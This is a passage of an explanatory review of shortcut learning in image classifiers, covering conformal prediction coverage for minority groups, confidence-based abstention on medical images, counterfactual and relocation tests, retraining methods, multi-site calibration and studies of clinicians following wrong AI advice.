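In its simplest form, the method takes 99 labelled cases that the model was not trained on and scores each one as 1 minus the model's probability for the true label. The 90th-smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new case, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the set has at least a 90% chance of including the true label. This guarantee holds however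 accurate or inaccurate the model is.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of cases whose prediction set includes the right label, not the share that the model answers. The rest of this section calls it the inclusion rate.

The guarantee holds even for the X-ray model that uses only the marker. Its confidence is always 95%, so the true label's score is 0.05 on the 95% of X-rays where the marker is right and 0.95 on the rest. The threshold for a 90% target is therefore 0.05, and every set contains only the label the marker indicates. The sets include the true label on 95% of X-rays, which is above the target, but on none of the bias-conflicting ones. If the model were used at a hospital where the marker was right half the time, the inclusion rate would fall to 50%. The guarantee would not apply there, because the new X-rays would not come from the same source as those used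 to set the threshold.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested the problem on real images in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. They trained simple classifiers on features from four pretrained networks and set a 90% coverage target for the prediction sets on Waterbirds pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. With CLIP features, the sets included the right label for 89% of all pictures but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

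A short formula explains how this can happen. If the small group makes up a share π of the cases and the threshold meets the target exactly, then

target − small group's rate = (1 − π) × (other groups' rate − small group's rate).

A group's failures affect the threshold less when the group is smaller. Waterbirds on land were 2.5% of the pictures used to set the threshold, so an inclusion rate of only 91% on the other pictures is enough to make up for a rate of 51% in this group.

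### Would a separate threshold for each group help?

Octadion and colleagues then gave each combination of bird and background its own threshold. The true label of a new picture is unknown, so the method checks each possible label against the threshold for that label and the picture's background. For a picture with a land background, it checks "waterbird" against the threshold for waterbirds on land and "landbird" against the one for landbirds on land. The table gives the inclusion rate in the worst group for ordinary training on Waterbirds.

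| Pretrained network | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% |

The remaining shortfall from 90% is about what one would expect when taking the lowest of four noisy estimates. On CelebA, the worst group's rate was already above 80% with a single threshold and rose to about 88%.

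Better training can also help when there is only one threshold. With the CLIP features, retraining the classifier on equal numbers of pictures from each group raised the worst group's rate to 85.0%. With separate thresholds, the training method made at most 2.4 points of difference on any of the eight combinations of network and dataset.

Separate thresholds raise the inclusion rate partly by giving both labels more often. With CLIP, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. If none of these sets were empty, the share containing both labels rose from about 8% to 28%. The share of single-label sets that were right rose from roughly 47% to 80%. This improves abstention, but about one in five of the remaining definite answers in the group would still be wrong.

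Changing the thresholds cannot give a model information it lacks. With separate thresholds, the marker-only X-ray model would give both labels for every X-ray, so it would never give a definite answer. The ideal model, which also uses the lung, would do the same at a 90% target. On bias-conflicting X-rays, the marker points to the wrong label, and the lung does too in 25% of cases, more than the 10% that the target allows.

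The method also requires someone to know the cue. Octadion and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise the background so that nobody had to label it in new pictures, though they still needed background labels for the training pictures. With the main scoring rule they used, the worst group's rate stayed within 2 points of the rate with true group labels in 30 of 34 tests.

Inclusion rates within the groups barely changed when the researchers varied how often the background matched the bird, from 95% down to 50%. This is expected because changing the proportions of the groups does not change the pictures in them, whereas a new hospital usually changes both.

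Larger prediction sets can have side effects when people use them to make decisions. In an experiment by Cresswell and others, cited by Octadion and colleagues, equalising inclusion rates between groups led to larger differences in outcomes than any other rule tested, because it widened the gap in set sizes.

### How do confidence scores perform on medical images?

Tests on medical images cover more kinds of error. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores, including ensembles, on six datasets, without deliberately changing the conditions between training and testing. None of the scores consistently beat ordinary softmax confidence at telling wrong answers from right ones.

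In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) extended the comparison to changed conditions in four tasks: classifying chest X-rays, skin lesions, cells under a microscope and lung nodules in CT scans. They altered images with blur, noise and changes in brightness. They also held out images from particular clinics or laboratory batches, and images of particular kinds of lesion or nodule.

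The table gives the results for softmax confidence. Each figure is the error rate among answered cases, averaged over all levels of coverage. A dash means the researchers did not run that test.

| Task | Same conditions | Altered images | New clinic or batch | New kind of lesion or nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
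| Cells | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | – | 12.1% |

Softmax confidence averaged over runs with Monte Carlo dropout was the best overall of the eight other scores. Its gains were small, such as a fall from 23.1% to 22.1% for chest X-rays from a new hospital, and it made no difference on skin lesions. The best result for any score on the new kinds of skin lesion was 45.5%, so abstention hardly helped there.

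One score, from a method that trains the network to estimate its own confidence, did best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but poorly on those from a hospital in Barcelona. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores reliably prevents silent failures, and that substantial numbers of these failures remain in three of the four tasks.

Many of these failures are probably not shortcut errors. In one group of skin images from a new clinic, some cancers looked benign because they were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. The appearance of the lesion itself misled the network. Some of the chest X-ray errors may have come from hospital cues, but the researchers did not vary those cues separately.

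Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation, blur or added noise. On unaltered images, this consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at finding errors for every family of models, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. It did help with some noisy images and with images altered to fool the model. On one set of retinal scans, many wrong predictions were stable under all the changes, partly because the diseases occurred in different proportions in the training and test sets. Shortcut errors could easily be stable too, since a model that uses a lake as a shortcut can still use it after the image is rotated slightly.

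Shin and Kim designed the detector CANARY for confident errors. It removes the main patterns of variation from a network's internal features and measures how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with softmax confidence. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, but the average gains were small. Among the three networks they report in detail, the largest gain in AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was from 0.832 to 0.841.

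None of those tests used a dataset built around a spurious cue. Shin and Kim write that CANARY cannot detect an error when the input's features are typical of the wrong class, which could be true of shortcut errors. If a network's features mostly describe the background, a photo of a woodpecker over a lake will have features typical of a waterbird.

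## How can shortcut errors be found or reduced before deployment?

Developers can find shortcut errors by changing a suspected cue and recording whether and how the model's output changes, or by testing the model on cases where the cue misleads. They can then retrain the model or remove the cue from its inputs. These remedies often raise accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate, but few studies have counted the confident errors that remain.

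### How to run a counterfactual test

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts, he had learned to read people's expressions and could not answer when the questioner's face was out of sight. A counterfactual test applies the same check to a model:

- Name a suspected cue, and collect cases whose right answer does not depend on it.
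- Make a second version of each case that differs only in the cue, by adding, removing, replacing or cropping it.
- Make a control version with a change of similar size elsewhere, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays.
- Run the model on every version, and record both the answer and the confidence.
- Count the right answers that turn wrong, then count how many of those wrong answers would still pass the abstention threshold.

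Most studies leave out the last count, which is the one that matters for abstention. Suppose a model classifies 100 X-rays correctly, and the developers then swap the side markers. The invented results below use a threshold of 0.9.

| Answer after the swap | Confidence | X-rays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.9 or more | 48 | correct answer |
| right | below 0.9 | 20 | abstention |
| wrong | below 0.9 | 24 | abstention |
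| wrong | 0.9 or more | 8 | silent failure |

The swap makes 32 answers wrong, but the threshold blocks 24 of them. The other eight make up 14% of the 56 answers the model still gives. A small test can easily miss such errors. If none of 50 altered images produces a confident error, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 6%.

*Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough test of this kind. The models tested compare satellite images from before and after a disaster and rate the damage to each building. Damaged buildings tend to stand near other damaged buildings, so a model can use the condition of a building's neighbours as a cue when rating it.

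The researchers cut out 500 damaged buildings and pasted each one, with its pixels unchanged, onto vacant ground among intact buildings. They also moved 500 intact buildings to sites among badly damaged ones. For disasters other than floods, the seven models tested this way labeled only 11% to 23% of the damaged buildings as damaged, but 73% to 87% of the intact ones. Visible seams from the pasting can't explain both results, because the same procedure produced errors in opposite directions. When the researchers erased the building, leaving only its damaged surroundings, the models still reported damage at 56% to 89% of the empty sites.

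These counts treat any probability of damage above 0.5 as "damaged". They show that the neighbourhood determines many answers, but not how many of the wrong answers would pass a threshold of 0.9.

### Testing at other sites and on conflicting cases

External validation means testing a model on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital. It can expose a shortcut if the cue is less reliable there. Excluding floods, only 10% of damaged buildings in the benchmark that Guo and colleagues used had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. Suppose a model uses damage to the surroundings as a cue, and detects 60% of damaged buildings whose surroundings are mostly intact and 95% of the others. It would find 92% of the damaged buildings in the benchmark but only 80% in İslahiye.

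A drop in performance at a new site may not be due to a shortcut, since the cameras and kinds of building usually change too. A model can also rely on a shortcut without any drop if the cue works at both sites, as chest drains do in most hospitals.

Sorting the test cases by label and cue gives a more specific result. This normally requires someone to label the cue, but Guo and colleagues could calculate the cue from the damage labels of buildings within about 30 metres. Nine models rated 94% to 96% of buildings correctly when at least three-quarters of the neighbours had the same level of damage, but each missed between a third and a half of the isolated damaged buildings. The model with the best overall score ranked fifth on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

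Poor results on conflicting cases don't prove that the cue is responsible, because those cases may be harder for other reasons. Another model, trained on tight crops showing only the building and a narrow rim around it, could not use the neighbourhood. It still missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed areas. Isolated damage may look different, for instance because there is less debris around it. The relocation test distinguishes this explanation from reliance on the neighbourhood.

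Real conflicting cases are also useful for checking the counterfactual test. An earlier team had retrained a model on artificial scenes, each with one damaged building pasted among intact ones. When Guo and colleagues tested that model, it detected 88% of the pasted buildings, but on real buildings that differed from their neighbours it did no better than before the retraining, apparently because it had learned what the artificial scenes looked like.

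### Why are heat maps weak evidence on their own?

A heat map can suggest which cue to test, but it does not measure the cue's effect. Software usually rescales the map so that the most influential region is the brightest, which hides how large the influence is.

Suppose a marker adds 0.6 to a model's log odds of pneumonia and the lung adds 0.4. The model is 73% confident with the marker and would be 60% confident without it. In a second model, the marker adds 6 and the lung adds 4, so its confidence is 99.995% with the marker and 98% without it. The two models' heat maps could look identical. Removing the marker would not change either model's answer, even though it is the brightest region on both maps.

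A heat map also shows where a model found its evidence without identifying what that evidence was. If a scanner leaves traces across the whole image, the map may highlight the lung when the model is responding to the scanner. This is a realistic concern because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

### Can a method find a cue that nobody suspects?

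Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, describe a method that searches a trained model for shortcuts without a list of suspects. It looks for features that lead the model to give the same answer to cases from different classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds that it labels "waterbird". It has three steps:

- Build a probe set from labelled cases that the model has not trained on. The method splits each class into a high-loss half and a low-loss half, then keeps the most confident cases in each. The high-loss half therefore supplies the model's confident errors, if it makes any.
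- Learn a few directions in the model's internal features. The method projects each case onto these directions and adjusts them until the projection alone reproduces the model's answer, right or wrong, while staying close to the original features.
- Retrain the last layer of the network to minimise λ × L₁ / L₂. Here L₁ is the loss on the full features, L₂ is the loss on the projections alone, and λ is a constant. A low value means that the model does well with the full features and badly with the suspected shortcut alone.

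Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. On chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis, race and gender, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. Zheng and colleagues did not report confidence after retraining, so we don't know how many of the confident errors the method starts from remain.

Someone also has to identify the cue, because the search yields only a direction in the network's features, which is a list of numbers. They have to look at the cases that score highest on it, guess what those cases share, and run a counterfactual test. The directions also may not be real shortcuts, since on the X-rays, retraining still helped somewhat when the directions were random.

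The choice of probe set matters more. When Zheng and colleagues took the probe set from the Waterbirds training pictures, the method barely helped, because the model already classified most of them correctly. Their main results use held-out pictures, which are unusually informative because the background often conflicts with the bird. According to Octadion and colleagues, the two match in only about 51% of the Waterbirds evaluation pictures, compared with 95% in training. A hospital that set aside some of its own X-rays would have far fewer cases in which the shortcut and the diagnosis conflict.

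### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. A network that relies on the background may still have useful features for the bird, but give them too little weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps all the features and refits only the last layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

In the earlier X-ray example, the ideal model adds or subtracts 1.10 log odds for the lung and 2.94 for the marker, so its confidence is 98.3% when the two agree and 86.4% when they disagree. In data with equal groups, the marker carries no information, so refitting reduces its weight to zero. The model is then 75% confident in every answer. Refitting corrects the confidence but doesn't make the lung easier to read, so a threshold of 0.9 stops every confident error only because the model abstains on every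 X-ray.

On real images, Octadion and colleagues found that, with one network, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 81.2% on Waterbirds and from 41.6% to 85.1% on CelebA. Their conformal prediction results are the nearest available evidence about confident errors, because when there are two labels, a prediction set that leaves out the right one often means that the model strongly favoured the wrong one. With a single threshold for all groups, the sets left out the right label for about 44% of images in the worst group on Waterbirds after ordinary training and about 15% after DFR.

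This large drop suggests that retraining reduces confident errors as well as raising accuracy. The evidence is indirect because the threshold is set separately for each model, not at a fixed level of confidence. Some of the sets are also empty.

Retraining may also reduce abstention when each group has its own threshold. With CLIP features, the best retraining method reduced the average prediction set for the worst group on Waterbirds from 1.28 labels to 1.16. Sets shrank in five of six comparisons, though Octadion and colleagues consider the evidence too weak to rank the methods.

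### Training without group labels

DFR requires a group label for each retraining example. Several methods try to infer these groups from the model's behaviour. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then gives the examples it got wrong extra weight in a second round of training. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) introduced SELF, whose best version selects examples on which the model's predictions differ from those of an earlier version of the model. It reportedly came close to DFR's performance without any group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the biased model's uncertainty instead.

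Many of the best results for such methods depend on group labels for tuning. Researchers often choose settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop training, that give the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists JTT's 81.1% on CelebA among results that need no group labels, but *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists the same figure as a result of tuning with them.

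Gourabathina and colleagues reran many of these methods without using group labels at any stage. They chose settings by accuracy on the worst class instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy. MARLA is their own method.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.4% |
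| SELF | 77.4% | 43.6% | 36.9% | 20.9% | 45.0% |
| Evidential Alignment | 78.9% | 65.7% | 48.4% | 65.6% | 74.5% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 75.8% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 75.3% |

JTT did worse than ordinary training on three of the five datasets. Zheng and colleagues also found JTT worse than ordinary training on CelebA when they had no group labels for tuning, so the problem is probably not specific to one team's code. The SELF results are less certain. SELF's accuracy on CivilComments had a standard deviation of 24 points over three runs, and a team testing a rival method may not find the best settings for it.

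MARLA starts with an ordinary model and a held-out fifth of the training data. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gave the correct label and γ is a constant. If γ is 5, a woodpecker that the model calls a waterbird with 0.97 confidence counts 110 times as much as a bird it labels correctly with the same confidence, while a blurred mallard that it mislabels with 0.55 confidence counts only 13 times as much. The method then finds the few directions in which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the model's scores along those directions only.

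The restriction seems to matter, because worst-group accuracy on the X-rays was 56.4% when Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change, compared with 75.3% under the restriction. Like the other studies of training without group labels, theirs measured only accuracy. MARLA concentrates on confident errors during training, but nobody has yet shown how many of them would pass a confidence threshold afterwards.

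### Removing the cue from the data

If developers know the cue, they can try to crop it out, paint over it or vary it during training. Cropping works very well against the neighbourhood shortcut. Guo and colleagues' tight-crop model classified 90% to 91% of the relocated damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4% to 5% of the relocated intact ones. But its overall score (an average of accuracy measures for the four damage levels) was 0.744, compared with 0.785 for a similar model whose input included the surroundings.

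Most of that loss came from floods, where cropping lowered the score by 0.09, compared with 0.01 in other disasters. The benchmark defines flood damage partly by the water around a building, so in a flood the surroundings are a core feature. Developers who remove a cue everywhere may therefore remove evidence that the model needs in some cases.

Guo and colleagues kept the surroundings but limited their influence. They trained a second model on images in which they had swapped the surroundings of half the buildings, so that the surroundings predicted damage less reliably. They then multiplied this model's probabilities by those of an existing model and the tight-crop model. For floods, they used only the existing model. With the combination, 40% to 69% fewer intact buildings were reclassified as "damaged" when relocated, and the overall score did not fall for any of the nine models they tried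 it with.

Multiplying the models' probabilities can lower confidence when they disagree and raise it when they agree. Suppose the existing model gives "intact" 0.97, but the tight-crop model gives "damaged" 0.99 and the swap-trained model gives it 0.6. After rescaling, the combined answer is "damaged" with confidence 0.82, so with a threshold of 0.9 the building would go to a person. But if all three models give the same answer with 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.999. That would be justified only if the models' errors were independent, which they may not be, since all three classify the same building. A developer would need to recalibrate the combined score before setting a threshold. Guo and colleagues used the score only to choose the most likely level of damage.

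Another option is to remove the cue from the network's internal features. Octadion and colleagues deleted the 20 directions that best predicted the background or the person's gender, and a classifier could then barely recover either. The worst group's inclusion rate changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, each group already had its own threshold, which keeps the rate near its target whatever the features contain, so the small change does not show that removal is useless.

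Developers can also train on counterfactual pairs, such as the same digit in two colours. In *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025), these pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. Each training step first reduces the difference in how the network processes the two inputs in a pair, then updates the network on the ordinary task. If the network predicts different labels for paired inputs too often, the method shrinks the second update so that the first dominates.

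The correction multiplies each feature by its final weight and compares the products across each pair. These products add up to the model's scores, so if they matched perfectly, changing the cue would alter neither the answer nor the confidence. The method therefore suits abstention better than one that only requires the labels to match, at least for cases that resemble the pairs.

### What can calibration at several hospitals reveal?

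Calibration on data from one source reveals little about shortcuts, but Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that calibration on several sources at once can reveal much more. For example, if 85% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the score may depend on a feature whose link to illness differs between hospitals.

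In the X-ray example, suppose the lung feature indicates the correct diagnosis 75% of the time at two hospitals, while the marker does so 95% of the time at hospital A and 75% at hospital B. Half of the patients at each hospital have pneumonia. The table gives the true probability of pneumonia for each combination of features.

| Lung points to | Marker points to | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
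| pneumonia | pneumonia | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| pneumonia | healthy | 13.6% | 50.0% |
| healthy | pneumonia | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| healthy | healthy | 1.7% | 10.0% |

A model trained on equal amounts of data from both hospitals would score the first row at 94.4%. This score is perfectly calibrated over the pooled X-rays but too low at A and too high at B. A model that uses only the lung gives 75% or 25%, and both figures are correct at both hospitals. The only other model that is calibrated at both gives every patient 50%, which is useless. Developers should therefore require accuracy as well as calibration.

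Wald and colleagues prove a general result for linear classifiers. If such a classifier is calibrated at more than twice as many sites as there are spurious features, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. With ten spurious features, that means at least 21 hospitals. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The features follow bell curves within each class, and there is unlimited data.
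- The core features behave the same way at every site, given the label.
- The label is equally common at every site.
- The spurious features vary enough between sites. If the marker were right 95% of the time at both hospitals, a model that used it would be calibrated at both and could still fail at a third.

The third assumption is often false in real hospitals. In Zech and colleagues' data, for example, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, so a model could fail this test without using a shortcut.

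Wald and colleagues used the theorem as motivation and tested the idea on real data. They added a penalty for miscalibration at each site to the training loss. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, this raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, though results for the original model varied widely between runs. A simpler method that only rescaled the finished model's scores to suit every training hospital reached 71.2%. Rescaling on the pooled data did equally well, so the gain from rescaling did not come from treating the hospitals separately.

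The approach may also help developers choose between models. Among 300 models trained on coloured digits, those with lower average calibration error across the training sites were much more accurate when the link between colour and digit reversed (a correlation of −0.92). *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and Liu, 2024) extends the theory with a form of multicalibration whose groups can depend on the label as well as the input, and shows that this is equivalent to the relationship between prediction and label staying the same across sites.

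In principle, calibration across sites directly reduces confident errors by lowering confidence to what the stable features can support. However, the experiments measured accuracy at new sites and did not count errors above a confidence threshold.

### When is it worth keeping a shortcut?

Removing a shortcut can make a model less accurate where the cue still holds. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary Waterbirds model with one trained by JTT. On birds with their usual backgrounds, the ordinary model was right 97% to 99% of the time and the JTT model 93% to 95%. On birds with misleading backgrounds, the ordinary model was right about 76% of the time and the JTT model about 87%. By these figures, the ordinary model would be more accurate overall if fewer than about 26% of the pictures had misleading backgrounds.

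Chen and colleagues therefore propose keeping both models and choosing between them. Their method, COSMOS, works as follows:

- It rescales each model's confidence on held-out data from the original source, so that the models have similar calibration errors.
- It sorts the new, unlabelled pictures into clusters of about 50, according to the models' scores.
- In each cluster, it uses the model with the highest average confidence.

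COSMOS averaged 91.7% accuracy on Waterbirds across many mixtures of usual and unusual backgrounds, compared with 90.7% for the JTT model and 87.2% for the ordinary one. It also beat each model used alone on two other image datasets. Its lead on Waterbirds depended on clustering, since choosing a model for each picture separately gave only 90.4%. On MultiNLI, clustering did not group similar cases together, and averaging the models' scores worked slightly better.

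COSMOS can work only if the shortcut model is less confident than the robust one on inputs where the cue is misleading. This condition fails in the X-ray example, where a marker-only model is always 95% confident and a lung-only model is always 75% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated at the original hospital, so rescaling changes nothing. COSMOS would choose the marker-only model for every cluster, even at a hospital where the marker was right only half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on the original data may not hold on new data. Clustering reduces random variation in confidence, but it cannot correct a model that is confidently wrong about a whole cluster.

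The method also needs a batch of cases to cluster, so it suits archived scans better than a self-driving car, which must decide immediately. Chen and colleagues advise against using it where the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or gender. They did not test it with abstention. Because it always selects the more confident model, it could leave fewer low-confidence answers for an abstention threshold to catch.

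### How far do these methods still depend on knowing the cue?

Most of these methods need developers to know the cue, label it or have data in which it varies. The 2026 results suggest that labels now matter less. On Waterbirds, MARLA's worst-group accuracy was 90.1% without group labels and 90.7% when Gourabathina and colleagues used them to choose its settings. On CelebA, the figures were 82.8% and 85.0%, and on the chest X-rays they were almost the same.

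Methods that rely on groups can have problems when only some of the groups are known. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups includes at least one that group DRO cannot safely leave out. If that group is left out, either ordinary training would have solved the remaining problem equally well, or group DRO may pick a model that does worse than ordinary training on the missing group. Their proof does not cover how often this happens.

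Their experiments with partial knowledge of the groups gave mixed results. In one, the researchers chose settings using only comments that mention Black people, then measured toxicity detection across all identity groups. Partial knowledge helped considerably, raising worst-group accuracy from 48.0% for ordinary training to between 66% and 67% for group DRO, DFR and MARLA. In another, they predicted outcomes for heart patients and chose settings using only the patients' ages. Automatic feature reweighting scored 84.0% in the worst group defined by age and sex, below the 91.1% for ordinary training. MARLA scored 92.6%, but its gain over ordinary training was smaller than the variation between its runs.

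The need for variation in the data has eased much less. MARLA can correct an error only if similar errors appear in the held-out data. The skin-lesion archive would provide no such errors, because none of its cancers had a coloured patch beside it, and ShortcutProbe would have the same problem. Counterfactual pairs can supply the missing cases, but only after someone suspects the patch.

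## What can human reviewers catch when the model does not abstain?

Reviewers can catch a confident error only if they see the case, so they miss these errors when a model refers only the cases it is unsure about to them. If reviewers see every case along with the model's answer, they can overrule it, but trials show that clinicians often follow wrong advice. Random audits of answered cases can reveal that a model is making confident errors, though they find only a few of them.

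### Referral and assistance

In a referral system, a person sees only the cases on which the model abstains. In an assistance system, a person decides every case and gets the model's answer as advice.

With a threshold of 0.9, the X-ray model that uses both the lung and the marker refers 2,750 of 10,000 X-rays and answers 7,250, of which 125 are wrong. A radiologist who diagnosed every referred X-ray perfectly would not correct any of those 125 errors, because she would not see them. If the model instead assisted her on every X-ray, she would see all 125, but each would have the same 98.3% confidence as the 7,125 right answers.

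Whether a radiologist could catch these errors depends on what she knows that the model doesn't. On all 125 X-rays the lung also points to the wrong diagnosis, so a radiologist who judged by the same feature would make the same mistake. The marker-only model's errors are easier to catch, because the lung points to the right diagnosis in 375 of the 500. Someone who read the lung and ignored the model's prediction would correct those 375. A doctor may also know the patient's history. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), a mathematical study of how to divide decisions between models and people, allows for this by giving the person a separate set of inputs.

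### How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, that were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

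*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The table gives the results of both studies by reader experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
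|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. It seemed to protect readers completely in the aneurysm study, but each figure comes from only 30 readings. In the mammography study, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so the benefit of right suggestions may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

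*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The simulated system was also wrong 30% of the time, while the X-ray model was wrong in only 1.7% of its confident answers. Rarer errors might be harder to catch. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-documented effect in which people searching images miss more targets when no more than a tenth of the images contain one. A radiologist who has just seen 57 right answers in a row has little reason to doubt the next one, though the effect found in image searches may not extend to a model's rare mistakes.

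Estimates of automation bias also depend on how a study counts it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That measure includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI. Comparing each reader's answers with and without the AI avoids this problem.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI product, using errors the product had really made. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. The AI marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms.

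On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these mammograms, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. On the false alarms, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI.

One likely reason is that the AI displayed any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a false alarm could come with a reassuringly low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it.

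All the readers worked without the AI first, so the study can't fully separate the AI's effect from that of a second reading. But rereading the images alone would not obviously make people miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. For shortcuts, the result suggests that the errors that are most dangerous when a model decides which cases to refer may also be the hardest to catch when it assists a doctor, because a classifier that confidently calls a cancer benign gives the doctor no particular place to look.

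### What if a shortcut produces the advice?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested advice from models that relied on shortcuts. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

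| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), even though they should have exposed the shortcut. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted features such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. This is a problem for any policy that relies on clinicians to check a model's reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has called on developers to make that reasoning as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

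A later trial found a much larger benefit from heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists in Milan each read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. When the AI's rating came first, the radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

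The two results may not conflict. The Milan team changed the model's output after the model had analysed the image, so the heat map may still have highlighted evidence for the original rating, contradicting the altered one. When a model relies on a shortcut, the heat map and the answer don't contradict each other, because both come from the same misleading cue. The heat-map session also came last, so the readers may have improved with practice.

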